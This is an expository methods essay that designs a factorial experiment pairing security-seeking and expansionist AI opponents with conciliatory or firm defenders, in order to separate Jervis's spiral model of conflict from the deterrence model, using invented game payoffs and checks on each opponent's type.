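# Crossing opponent type with defender posture: an experiment to tell spiral failures from deterrence failures among AI agents

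## Two explanations of conflict and the experiment that separates them

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two explanations from international relations of how misjudgement can lead to war. In the spiral model, a state threatens an opponent that wanted only safety, and the opponent fights out of fear. In the deterrence model, a state yields to an opponent that wanted gains, and the concession tempts the opponent into fighting. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1976) compared the two in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and scholars still disagree about which model fits which war.

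AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, can end up in either kind of conflict when one can gain or lose by attacking another. Unlike a historian, an experimenter working with AI agents can set what an agent stands to gain from an attack and how its counterpart treats it, then run the encounter hundreds of times. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter pairs each type of opponent with each kind of treatment and checks whether firmness makes conflict more frequent with one type and less frequent with the other.

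### Opposite errors and opposite remedies

Jervis's spiral begins when a state arms itself for protection. Its neighbours cannot see its motives, so they assume the worst and arm in turn. The first state, sure of its own peaceful intentions, takes their response as proof of hostility and arms further. The remedy is conciliation, which removes the fear that drives the spiral. The standard example is the outbreak of war in 1914. On this reading, the European powers mistook one another's precautions for plans to attack and went to war over differences that diplomacy could have resolved.

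Deterrence theory starts instead from an aggressor that doubts the resolve of the states in its way. Offers of compromise deepen that doubt, so the remedy is firmness. An example is the 1930s, when British and French concessions left Hitler with a low opinion of the two countries' staying power. According to Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, even in September 1939 Hitler expected them to fight but doubted that they would carry on once Poland had fallen.

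Neither war fits its model very well. Jervis (1988) conceded in *War and Misperception* that the powers may have judged one another's intentions more or less correctly before 1914, and that a correct reading of Hitler would have started the war sooner, since both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. He kept the models anyway, as summaries of two sets of dynamics. He also thought that their supporters disagree less about theory than about the adversary. Those who believe the other state is frightened recommend conciliation, while those who believe it is greedy recommend firmness. If he is right, each model can be true of a different kind of opponent, and the hypothesis to test is that the opponent's aims determine whether a threat deters or provokes it.

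MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera restated the two models in a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In both, a state chooses a policy because it expects the other side to comply, and the policy backfires. In the spiral model, the state punishes the other side, which becomes angry or frightened and widens its aims or grows readier to use force. The state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. In the deterrence model, the state appeases the other side, which attributes the concession to its own threats and makes new demands. When the state finally changes course, the other side mistakenly dismisses the warning and goes too far.

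Van Evera calls inducements carrots and threats of punishment sticks. He counts four ways in which another state can respond to them:

- either works, so that both improve its behaviour;
- neither works, and both make its behaviour worse;
- only carrots work, and sticks make its behaviour worse;
- only sticks work, and carrots make its behaviour worse.

The choice between rewards and threats is critical when one works and the other backfires. A spiral requires an opponent that responds well only to rewards, while the deterrence model requires one that responds well only to threats.

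### What a record of escalation leaves open

Suppose two agents exchange threats for twenty rounds and then one attacks. A spiral would produce this record, but so would the last stage of appeasement, because by then the appeaser has given up on concessions and is also making threats.

A plain clash of aims can also produce escalation that looks like a spiral. Jervis's example is the conflict between the United States and Japan, which grew through the 1930s to the American oil embargo of 1941 and, four months later, the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than see Japan succeed, so the escalation mostly revealed aims that were already incompatible. Historians have also disagreed about whether the Seven Years' War was a spiral or a clash of aims. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody had wanted the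 war and that France and Britain had magnified a trivial quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey replied that dominance in North America had been at stake from the start.

Jervis thinks a state's intentions may remain impossible to establish even when every relevant record is open. He himself acknowledged in *Psychology and Security* that he had given different answers over the years to the question of whether each side's search for security drove the Cold War.

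Another obstacle would remain even with better archives, and explaining it requires exact terms. The experimenter sets the posture of one agent, the *defender*, and measures how the other agent, the *opponent*, responds. A *posture* is the defender's policy towards the opponent, which can be conciliatory, neutral or firm. A *security-seeking opponent* gains nothing from conquest and attacks only because it fears being attacked. An *expansionist opponent*, which some writers call greedy, gains from conquest and attacks when it expects little resistance. (Charles Glaser's wider typology includes other types, such as the insecure greedy opponent, which both gains from conquest and fears attack.) Here, a program "fears" attack if it expects to lose more by waiting for one than by striking first, whether or not it has feelings.

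A *spiral failure* is a conflict with a security-seeking opponent that firmness caused and conciliation would have avoided. A *deterrence failure* is a conflict with an expansionist opponent that conciliation encouraged and firmness would have avoided. Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the defender had taken the other posture, which we can't observe in a single history because the defender takes only one.

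### The factorial design

Jervis's advice to policymakers comes close to the solution. Domsalla, in a set of course notes titled *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, quotes him as urging them to estimate how the other side will respond if their image of it is correct, and also how it will respond if its intentions differ from the ones they think probable. An experimenter can produce the second response, which a policymaker can only imagine.

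In experimental design, a *factor* is a condition that the experimenter varies on purpose, and its settings are its *levels*. The two factors here are opponent type and defender posture, each with two levels. A *factorial design* includes every combination of levels, and each combination is a *cell*, so this experiment has four cells. A *run* is one complete play of the game. The *conflict rate* of a cell is the share of its runs in which the opponent attacks first.

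The table gives the prediction for each cell. The rates in it are invented, purely to make the arithmetic visible.

| Opponent type | Conciliatory defender | Firm defender | Firm minus conciliatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | less conflict (0.20) | more conflict, through spiral failures (0.50) | positive (+0.30) |
| Expansionist | more conflict, through deterrence failures (0.70) | less conflict (0.40) | negative (−0.30) |

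The last column gives the *posture effect*, which is the conflict rate under firmness minus the rate under conciliation for one opponent type. Statisticians call this a *simple effect*, the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. The posture effect also measures how common the failures are. In 100 runs against a firm defender, the security-seeking opponent attacks 50 times. It would have attacked about 20 times under conciliation, so firmness accounts for a net 30 attacks. We can't identify those attacks from individual runs, because spiral failure appears only as a difference between cells.

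A *main effect* is the effect of a factor averaged over the levels of the other factor. In the invented figures, the main effect of opponent type is 0.20, since the expansionist opponent attacks in 0.55 of runs on average and the security-seeking opponent in 0.35. The main effect of posture is zero, since the conflict rate averaged over the two opponent types is 0.45 under both conciliation and firmness. An experimenter who looked only at main effects would report that posture makes no difference, although it changes the conflict rate by 30 percentage points against each opponent, in opposite directions.

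The zero also means that a defender gains nothing by switching postures if it faces the two types equally often and cannot tell them apart. Jervis saw the same problem for states. He recommended policies that combined credible threats with credible reassurance and would not fail disastrously if their assumptions proved wrong. He added that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

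Two factors show an *interaction* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The *interaction contrast* measures it, as the posture effect for security-seeking opponents minus the posture effect for expansionist ones:

0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60

A large contrast is not enough to support the two models together, because it can arise even when the same posture works better against both opponents. If we change one invented figure so that the security-seeking opponent attacks a firm defender in 0.15 of runs instead of 0.50, its posture effect becomes −0.05 and the contrast is −0.05 − (−0.30) = 0.25. Firmness now works better against both opponents, though more so against the expansionist one, and there are no net spiral failures. If we instead keep that figure at 0.50 and have the expansionist opponent attack a firm defender in 0.75 of runs rather than 0.40, its posture effect becomes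 +0.05 and the contrast is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Conciliation then works better against both, so an analyst who saw only the contrast could not tell the two cases apart.

The prediction is therefore a *crossover interaction*, in which the posture effect is positive for the security-seeking opponent and negative for the expansionist one. The right treatment for one opponent is the wrong treatment for the other only if the signs differ. A change of sign also holds whether the analyst compares rates or odds, because the odds rise whenever the rate does. A difference in size may appear in rates but not in odds. The statistical test has to establish both signs.

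Recovering Van Evera's four responses requires a third, neutral posture, which shows what the opponent does without carrots or sticks. With only conciliation and firmness, the posture effect is zero both for an opponent that carrots and sticks calm equally and for one that they provoke equally. The invented rates for the security-seeking opponent are 0.35 against a neutral defender, 0.20 against a conciliatory one and 0.50 against a firm one, so only carrots calm it. The corresponding rates for the expansionist opponent are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.40, so only sticks calm it.

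### Known types, assigned postures, a measured response

The experimenter has to know each opponent's type before play begins, because labelling an opponent expansionist for attacking a conciliatory defender assumes the result. The experiment also needs a *manipulation check*, a separate measurement showing that each opponent and posture is what the experimenter meant it to be. Van Evera writes that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors, and that appeasement may be safer with them. An opponent that gains from conquest may therefore not respond to firmness as the deterrence model predicts.

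On his account, whether concessions or threats work better depends on more than the opponent's type. Concessions are more dangerous when the other side's claims are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when the resources it demands would help it take more. If the expansionist opponent in an experiment were also the stronger one, the analyst could not tell whether type or strength had reversed the effect of posture. The experiment should therefore keep strength, resources and rules the same in all cells.

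Next, the experimenter has to assign the postures, preferably at random. States choose their own postures based on what they believe about the opponent, which distorts any comparison of firm states with conciliatory ones. If defenders usually judge opponents well, so that 80% of the opponents facing firmness are expansionist and 80% of those facing conciliation are security-seeking, then with the invented rates conflict breaks out in 0.42 of the firm encounters and 0.30 of the conciliatory ones, and firmness looks harmful. If defenders usually judge badly, so that both percentages fall to 20%, the figures become 0.48 and 0.60 and firmness looks helpful, even though each type of opponent responds to each posture in the same way as before.

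Both models partly explain why a state picks the wrong policy, but this experiment cannot test that part because the experimenter sets the defender's posture. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, and separates them from conflicts in which a state knows that its precautions threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. The definition of spiral failure used here covers both kinds because it does not mention the defender's beliefs. Keeping the posture fixed for a whole run also excludes the late stage of the deterrence model, in which the opponent does not believe a defender that has just turned firm. Studying that stage would require a defender that switches posture partway through.

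Finally, the conflict rate counts only runs in which the opponent attacks first, because the experiment is meant to measure the opponent's response to the defender's posture. If it counted every outbreak of fighting, a firm defender that sometimes struck first would raise the rate through its own attacks, even if its posture had no effect on the opponent. Peaceful runs count in the denominator, which is an advantage over the historical literature. Jervis observed that scholars have studied conflicts far more often than peaceful dealings, and so know little about how accurate perceptions are when nothing goes wrong.

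## Choosing a game in which both predictions can come true

Firmness cannot deter an opponent whose best choice is to attack whatever the defender does, and it cannot provoke one whose best choice is always to wait. In either case, the payoffs alone make the posture effect zero. Several games that researchers use to study conflict have this flaw for at least one of the two opponents.

### Games that allow only one kind of failure

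*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes relations between states using two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, which each prefers to the rabbit he could catch alone. A hunter who understands the game leaves his post only if he expects someone else to leave. The Prisoner's Dilemma adds a second reason to defect, because a player does best by exploiting a cooperative partner. If the players meet only once, defecting is the only rational choice.

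The Stag Hunt, the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are all unsuitable for this experiment. In a Stag Hunt, the opponent gains nothing from a defender that yields, so deterrence failures cannot occur. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent attacks whether the defender is conciliatory or firm. In Chicken, mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players, so the opponent's best reply to a defender committed to firmness is to back down, and firmness never provokes an attack.

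A more realistic game leaves each player unsure which kind of opponent it faces. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use such a game to model the security dilemma, the problem that one state's efforts to protect itself can make others less safe. Each player chooses a dovish or a hawkish action, and a "normal" player has these payoffs:

| Own action | Other player dovish | Other player hawkish |
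|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 1 | −l |
| Hawkish | g | 0 |

Here l is positive and g is below 1, so a normal player does best by matching the other player's action. A "bad" player always takes the hawkish action.

How much mistrust does it take to turn a normal player hawkish? Let μ be the probability that the other player is bad, and suppose that the other player is dovish if it is normal. The dovish action then pays 1 with probability 1 − μ and −l with probability μ. The hawkish action pays g with probability 1 − μ and otherwise nothing. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) compare the two and find that the dovish action is at least as good when

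(1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g

which rearranges to

μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

With invented values of 0.5 for g and 1 for l, the cutoff is one third. Raising l to 2 lowers it to one fifth, and raising g to 0.8 while l stays at 1 lowers it to one sixth. Less mistrust is needed to start a conflict when a player gains more by striking first or loses more when the other side strikes first.

Peace requires trust on both sides. If one player's mistrust exceeds the cutoff, that player turns hawkish, and the other, foreseeing this, turns hawkish too. Even when both trust each other enough, mutual hawkishness remains an equilibrium, because neither player would gain by changing its action alone. The payoffs then don't determine whether two normal agents will fight, which is a problem for an experimenter who needs a clear prediction.

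The larger problem is that the bad opponent attacks in every run under both postures. Suppose the normal opponent attacks in 0.20 of runs under conciliation and 0.50 under firmness, like the security-seeking opponent in the running example. The interaction contrast is then 0.30 − 0 = 0.30. All of it comes from spiral failures, and no amount of data from this game could show that firmness deters anyone.

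Acemoglu and Wolitzky model deterrence separately, with an attacker that moves first and a defender that responds to what it sees. The attacker earns 1 if both are dovish, 0 if both are hawkish, x if it attacks and the defender gives way, and −z if it holds back and the defender retaliates anyway. Since x is above 1 and z is positive, the attacker would do better by attacking if the defender's action were fixed. But if the defender always matches what it sees, the attacker earns 0 by attacking and 1 by holding back, so it holds back.

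Mistakes weaken this logic. Let π be the probability that the defender misreads restraint as an attack, and r the probability that it retaliates when it sees an attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that restraint is at least as good for the attacker when

r ≥ (x − 1) / (x − π(1 + z))

With invented values of 2 for x, 1 for z and 0.1 for π, the defender has to retaliate at least 56% of the time to deter an attack. Each increase in r lowers the attacker's payoff from attacking in proportion to x, and its payoff from restraint in proportion to π(1 + z). Because π(1 + z) is assumed to be below 1 and x above 1, a higher r always makes restraint relatively more attractive, so firmness in this game can deter an attack but can't provoke one.

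The deterrence model is a further reason for the experimenter to set the posture rather than let the defender choose it. In equilibrium both players randomise, and the attacker attacks just often enough to leave the defender indifferent between retaliating and giving way. The attack rate therefore depends on the defender's payoffs, not the attacker's. If the defender's g and l are 0.5 and 1, raising x from 2 to 4 makes the attacker greedier but leaves the attack rate at about 5%. Only the retaliation rate changes, rising from 56% to 79%. An experimenter who made the attacker greedier and let the defender adjust could find no change in attacks, and might wrongly conclude that greed has no effect.

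### A game with room for fear and greed

The following game is invented, and it is about as small as a game can be while still allowing both failures. The opponent decides once whether to attack or wait. If it attacks, the defender resists with probability r. An attack that meets no resistance gains G, and one that meets resistance costs K. If the opponent waits, the defender strikes first with probability s, which costs the opponent L. The opponent attacks if

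(1 − r)G − rK > −sL

The left side is the expected payoff from attacking and the right side is the expected payoff from waiting. G measures greed and L measures how badly a first strike would hurt, so the formula includes both motives. K is 2 throughout. A conciliatory defender has r = 0.2 and s = 0.02, and a firm one has r = 0.8 and s = 0.3. Firmness therefore makes both attacking and waiting riskier.

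Two values of G and two of L give four opponents. Each cell lists the payoff from attacking, then the payoff from waiting.

| Opponent | G | L | Conciliatory defender | Firm defender | What keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, not greedy | 0 | 1 | −0.40, −0.02: waits | −1.60, −0.30: waits | either posture |
| Insecure, not greedy | 0 | 10 | −0.40, −0.20: waits | −1.60, −3.00: attacks | only conciliation |
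| Secure, greedy | 5 | 1 | 3.60, −0.02: attacks | −0.60, −0.30: waits | only firmness |
| Insecure, greedy | 5 | 10 | 3.60, −0.20: attacks | −0.60, −3.00: attacks | neither posture |

These are Van Evera's four responses to carrots and sticks, if "works" means "keeps the peace" rather than "improves behaviour". In the experiment, the security-seeking opponent is insecure and not greedy, and the expansionist is secure and greedy. Since each opponent always picks the better option, every conflict rate is 0 or 1, and the posture effects are +1 for the security-seeking opponent and −1 for the expansionist.

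Jervis compares two historical states that resemble the two opponents without greed. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, because its geography and political stability gave it time to respond once an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on all sides and could not safely wait that long, so it had to threaten or harm others to protect itself.

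The two predictions hold only for certain values of L and G. An opponent with G = 0 produces a spiral failure if L is between about 5.3 and 20. Below that range it does not attack even a firm defender, and above it the 2% risk from a conciliatory defender is enough to make it attack. An opponent with L = 1 produces a deterrence failure if G is between about 0.5 and 6.5. Below that range it does not attack even a conciliatory defender, and above it it attacks even a firm one.

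Some margins in the table are small. Against a conciliatory defender, the security-seeking opponent prefers waiting by only 0.2, so a learning agent that slightly misjudged the payoffs could attack. Raising K from 2 to 3 leaves all eight decisions unchanged and increases the smallest margin to 0.4. Experimenters can easily check such changes on paper before running the experiment.

The game also assumes that an attack removes the danger of a first strike. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, noted that there is no danger of war between two security seekers unless striking first brings an advantage, and the invented game shows why. Suppose an attack removes only a fraction f of the danger. Against a firm defender, the security-seeking opponent expects to lose 1.6 by attacking but saves 3f, so it has a reason to attack only if f is above about 0.53, which means the attack must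 remove slightly more than half the danger.

### Greed and insecurity vary separately

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, objected that the spiral and deterrence models overlook some types of adversary, most importantly states that are both greedy and insecure. The deterrence model assumes a greedy adversary that is secure, while the spiral model assumes an insecure adversary that is not greedy. Glaser treated greed and insecurity as separate features, each a matter of degree.

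The last row of the table shows how such an opponent would behave. It attacks a conciliatory defender because it gains from conquest. It also attacks a firm defender, because it expects to lose 0.6 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If the experimenter chose this opponent to represent expansionists, firmness would fail to deter it, and the result would look like evidence against the deterrence model even though the opponent attacked out of fear.

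Raising the opponent's greed, G, cannot by itself change the posture effect from +1 to −1 if the opponent always picks the better option. A higher G makes attacking more attractive and leaves the payoff from waiting unchanged, so if an opponent with no greed attacks a firm defender, a greedier one with the same L will attack too, and firmness will not have deterred it. The full reversal also requires the expansionist to have less to fear from a first strike, so L is 1 for the expansionist and 10 for the security seeker.

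With that choice, the two main opponents differ in both greed and insecurity, so a change in the sign of the posture effect between them does not reveal which feature caused it. Including the other two opponents makes it possible to separate the features. Going from G = 0 to G = 5 lowers the posture effect by 1 at either value of L, and going from L = 1 to L = 10 raises it by 1 at either value of G, so both features contribute equally in this game. I expect results from real agents to be less tidy, which is a reason to run all four types if the budget allows.

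Agents that sometimes pick the worse option would also blur the picture. Suppose an agent attacks more often as attacking becomes more attractive relative to waiting. Moving from conciliation to firmness changes the advantage of attacking by

−0.6(G + 2) + 0.28L

If L is 10, this is +1.6 for an opponent with no greed and −1.4 for one with G = 5. Greed alone can then reverse the sign of the posture effect, even though the insecure greedy opponent would still attack most firm defenders. The analyst should therefore look at the conflict rates as well as the signs.

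Greed and fear also become hard to separate when conquest brings safety. In Jervis's example, France's leaders in 1799 wanted to protect the Republic and the satellite regimes around it, but believed that only an offensive could do so. It made no difference to the neighbours that France was not attacking out of greed. Glaser similarly argued about 1914 that evidence that Germany wanted to expand does not refute the spiral model unless insecurity played no part in that wish. In an experiment, if captured resources protected the opponent in later rounds, a security seeker would have a reason for conquest. The rules of the game would then make G positive even though the experimenter had set it to zero.

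### Firmness without the threat of a first strike

Suppose the firm defender still resists 80% of attacks but strikes first with probability 0.02, like the conciliatory one. The security-seeking opponent now expects −1.6 from attacking and −0.2 from waiting, so it waits and the spiral disappears. The insecure greedy opponent expects −0.6 from attacking and −0.2 from waiting, so it waits too. Both secure opponents also wait, so this defender keeps the peace with all four types.

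Jervis explained in 1978 why such a posture matters. The security dilemma depends heavily on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also allow it to attack. If they don't, the state can make itself safer without making others less safe. He mentions that before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson planned to put guns only at the back of merchant ships so that the ships could not start a fight. In the invented game, the guns would have raised r and left s unchanged.

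Glaser likewise observed that a purely defensive strategy, even one that a state adopts on its own, has most of the key features of a cooperative policy. A defender can therefore use it against an insecure greedy opponent, making conquest harder without adding to the opponent's fear. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) still gives deterrence as the standard prescription for a greedy state, while an insecure state requires policymakers to consider the security dilemma.

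If the firm defender has only a wall, the experiment will therefore find no spirals. That finding is correct for that defender, and it may even be the experiment's most useful policy lesson. But it doesn't show how a frightened opponent responds to a threat, because the defender made none. To test the spiral model, the firm posture needs to include a capacity to strike first. A purely defensive firm posture can be added as a further condition to check whether the threat caused the attacks.

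Jervis thought that defence and offence were sometimes hard to tell apart. Anti-aircraft weapons look defensive because they have to wait for the other side's planes, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Fortifications can also help an aggressor. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their foreign policies once they saw that new defences in the west kept France from entering German territory. A shield may therefore raise the opponent's estimate of s by making it safer for the defender to strike. The formula uses this estimate, whatever the defender actually plans.

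Jervis's other variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take the other side's territory or to hold one's own. He combined the two variables into four possible worlds. In the most dangerous, offence has the advantage and offensive postures look the same as defensive ones, so states that want only safety acquire the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to this world, at least as its leaders saw it. In the safest world, defence has the advantage and defensive postures look different from offensive ones.

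The game cannot be too close to the safest world. If defence is so strong that even a conciliatory defender repels 90% of attacks, the expansionist opponent expects −1.3 from attacking and waits under both postures, so there are no deterrence failures to find. A strong defence can also remove spiral failures, because a first strike by either side achieves little. The offensive advantage cannot be too large either. If a conciliatory defender could do enough damage with a rare first strike, a security seeker would attack it too, and conciliation would no longer keep the peace.

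### Rational fear and the frequency of tragic spirals

In the invented game, the opponent's estimate of s jumps from 0.02 to 0.3 when the defender is firm. A rational opponent could become more suspicious in this way. Writers on the spiral model often blame psychological bias for growing suspicion, and Kydd built a model of an arms race in 1997 to find out whether bias was necessary. He found that when states do not know one another's aims or how much the other side trusts them, a military build-up can rationally increase fear without any bias.

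A build-up is weak evidence of aggressive aims. In one equilibrium of Kydd's model, a security seeker that trusts the other side reveals its type by not building. A fearful one does build, so an observer cannot tell it apart from a greedy state.

A hypothetical population of 100 defenders shows how the inference works. Fifty are firm, and 15 of them will strike first. The other fifty are conciliatory, and one of them will strike first. Before seeing a defender's posture, an opponent should estimate the risk of a first strike at 16 in 100. It should raise that estimate to 15 in 50, or 0.3, after seeing firmness, and lower it to 1 in 50, or 0.02, after seeing conciliation. The game uses these two probabilities, which follow directly from the counts. The higher estimate will still be too high for the 35 firm defenders who won't strike first.

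The same reasoning limits what can count as conciliation. Kydd pointed out that an aggressive state would willingly make a concession with no military value, so making one reassures nobody. But a concession can also be too risky to make. In an experiment, a conciliatory defender should therefore give up something that a defender planning an attack would want to keep.

Rational fear can lead to a *tragic spiral*, a conflict between two players that both wanted only security. In his 2005 book on trust, Kydd concluded that tragic spirals probably make up a small share of observed conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote that conclusion and accept it for a single encounter, but dispute it for players that meet repeatedly.

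Their argument uses a version of the security dilemma in which the players move in turn and the second player sometimes misreads a dovish move as hawkish. Suppose 10% of players are bad, g is 0.5, l is 1, and 10% of dovish moves are misread. In a single encounter, a normal player starts dovishly and a normal responder copies the move it thinks it saw. Two normal players then come into conflict only through a misreading, and such pairs account for 30% of all conflicts. If only 1% of dovish moves are misread, the share falls to 4%, as Kydd would predict.

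In the repeated game, the players take turns moving first, and only the player who misread a move knows what it saw. So the other player can't tell whether a hawkish response is retaliation for an imagined attack or a sign of bad intentions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that normal players who remember everything can get stuck in permanent conflict after a single error. If both players could see every misreading, normal players would eventually settle into peace, because each would know when the other's hawkish move came from a misreading.

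Players with very short memories go through cycles instead. They know how long the game has lasted but remember only the other side's last opening move. The longer two players have had to fall into conflict by accident, the weaker their conflict is as evidence about the other's type. After enough periods, a normal player tries the dovish action again. When errors are rarer, an apparent attack is stronger evidence of a bad opponent, so the players wait longer before trying peace. In the example, they wait 2 periods if errors happen 10% of the time, 12 periods at 1%, and 118 periods at 0.1%.

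The table shows the share of conflict that involves two normal players, calculated from their equations with these invented values. For the repeated game, this is the share of conflict periods in which both players are normal.

| Chance of misreading a dovish move | Single encounter | Repeated game with short memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 38% |
| 1% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% |

Better information nearly eliminates tragic conflict in a single encounter. In the repeated game it stops helping, because rarer errors start fewer conflicts but make each one last longer. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that players care only about the current period, so they never accept a short-term risk to find out whether the other side is peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that forward-looking leaders could end a conflict by taking that risk.

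The experiment cannot settle the dispute over how common tragic spirals are, because the experimenter decides how many opponents of each type there are, but the dispute still matters for choosing the game. In repeated play with private errors, a security-seeking opponent may attack a conciliatory defender because it misread an earlier move. Such attacks raise its conflict rate under conciliation and can hide part of the posture effect. It is safer to start with a single decision and a posture the opponent can see without error, and to add repetition and noise only after both predictions have come true in the simple game.

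### A checklist for accepting a game

Before building any agents, the experimenter can test a candidate game on paper. It is suitable if all of the following hold:

- With no gain from conquest, the opponent does better by waiting against the conciliatory defender and by attacking the firm one. This requires an attack to remove a large part of the danger the opponent faces.
- The expansionist opponent does better by attacking the conciliatory defender and by waiting against the firm one. A type that always attacks fails this test.
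- The firm posture raises both the chance of resistance and the opponent's estimate of the chance of a first strike.
- The conciliatory posture gives up something of value to a defender that plans to attack.
- Conquest doesn't make the opponent safer later in the game.
- Every cell has one predicted outcome, and the margin between attacking and waiting is wide enough to survive small errors of judgement.
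- The experimenter fixes the defender's posture for the whole run, and the defender does not adapt to the opponent's type.
- The opponent sees the posture before it decides, and the log records what it saw.
- The experimenter can change greed and insecurity separately, so that the insecure greedy opponent can be tested on its own.

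## Building the opponents, the postures and the baselines

Once a game passes the checklist, it needs opponents whose goals match their labels and defender postures that differ only in the ways the experimenter chose. Psychologists have worked on both problems since about 1960 by pairing people with programmed partners, and several of their methods carry over to AI agents.

### Three ways to build an opponent

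The simplest opponent follows a scripted rule, such as "attack if the chance of a first strike exceeds 10%". It costs almost nothing to run, and the experimenter knows exactly how it will behave. But its author has already decided how it responds to firmness, so a crossover in its conflict rates is no evidence for either model. Scripts are still useful for checking the statistical test before paying for more elaborate opponents. The test should find a reversal when the experimenter has written one into the scripts, and find none when the scripts ignore the defender's posture.

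A reward function sets what the opponent gains and loses, but not how it behaves. In the invented game, the experimenter would set G, the gain from conquest, and L, the loss from a first strike, and a learning algorithm would look for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The reward has no term for firmness, so a reversal has to come from the payoffs and the learning. But learning can fail. An opponent that has rarely suffered a first strike may not have learned to avoid one, and it will then act like a secure opponent even though L is 10. An unintended reward can also change the opponent's type. If the code adds a small bonus for every captured square, the security seeker becomes an insecure greedy opponent.

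A written role describes a language model's aims in ordinary words. The experimenter can write one in minutes, without a training run, and can include aims that are hard to express as numbers. The danger is that the role also determines how the model behaves. A model given the role of a ruthless empire may attack because such empires attack in the stories it was trained on, even when the payoffs favour waiting. The result is then no more informative than one from a scripted opponent. A role should state what the opponent gains and loses and leave out how it acts, though the exact wording needs its own tests. The model may also have habits that no role removes, such as a reluctance to attack anyone.

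Experiments with people have either assigned participants a motive or measured one. Keiffer and Deutsch assigned one in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, a technical report from the 1960s. They told all participants to make as much money as they could, and left words such as "game", "opponent" and "partner" out of the instructions to avoid suggesting a competitive or cooperative mood.

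Van Lange and Visser (1999), in *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, measured it instead. Before the main task, each participant made nine choices about dividing points with an imaginary other person. One choice offered these options:

- 480 points for oneself and 80 for the other, which gives the largest lead (competitive);
- 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, which gives the most to oneself (individualistic);
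- 480 for each, which gives the largest and most equal total (prosocial).

Participants received a motive's label if at least six of their nine choices matched that motive. The researchers left out the 39 of 180 participants who fitted no label.

When motives are measured, people with different motives may also differ in other ways that affect how they play. Assigning motives avoids this, but the instruction may not produce the intended motive. With AI agents, the experimenter can do both, first assigning the type and then measuring it. It is best to decide in advance what to do with opponents that fail the measurement, because keeping mislabelled opponents weakens the contrast between types, so the experiment needs more runs.

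### Two checks before the main experiment

In the first manipulation check, the defender has a prize to take, will not resist an attack and will never strike first, so only an opponent that gains from conquest has a reason to attack. In the second check, there is no prize, and the defender will strike first with probability 0.3 unless the opponent attacks it. The defender still will not resist an attack, so only an opponent that fears a first strike has a reason to attack.

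Both checks need a small fee for attacking. Without one, a security seeker facing an undefended prize expects zero whether it attacks or waits, so it might attack at random. With a fee of 1, attacking yields G − 1 in the first check and waiting yields 0. In the second check, attacking yields −1 and waiting yields −0.3L. The table applies these formulas to the four opponents in the invented game, listing the payoff from attacking before the payoff from waiting.

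| Opponent | Prize without threat | Threat without prize |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, not greedy | −1, 0: waits | −1, −0.3: waits |
| Security-seeking (insecure, not greedy) | −1, 0: waits | −1, −3: attacks |
| Expansionist (secure, greedy) | 4, 0: attacks | −1, −0.3: waits |
| Insecure, greedy | 4, 0: attacks | −1, −3: attacks |

Each of the four opponents gives a different pair of answers to the two checks, so the pair identifies the opponent. The second check works only if the fee is between 0.3 and 3, because a smaller fee would let the expansionist pre-empt and a larger one would stop the security seeker from pre-empting.

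Neither check compares a firm defender with a conciliatory one, so using them to confirm an opponent's type does not assume the result of the main experiment. For example, a security seeker so nervous that it also attacks conciliatory defenders would pass both checks but show no posture effect.

The game in *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) closely resembles the second check, but with human players. Two players each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000, and took away the other's ability to strike back. Pressing never earned anyone money. According to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), which repeated the experiment with smaller sums, almost half of the participants pressed when both players could. When only one player had a working button, 1 participant out of 26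 pressed it. The one-button condition removed the danger and left only spite as a motive, so fear accounts for nearly all of the attacks.

The repetition also suggests that fear may depend on how much is at stake. Its 176 students received 1,000 yen each, and a player who was attacked lost 500 yen. In the repetition, 19% attacked, compared with about 30% in the comparable part of the earlier study. Attacking cost 100 yen in both games, but being attacked cost 1,000 yen in the original. A player who is sure of being faster should therefore attack if the chance of being attacked is above 10% in the original and above 20% in the repetition. The lower attack rate fits this arithmetic, although the two studies used different participants and time limits.

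The first manipulation check on the security seeker serves the same purpose as the single working button. It tests whether the security seeker attacks when there is no threat, since fear is not the reason for such an attack.

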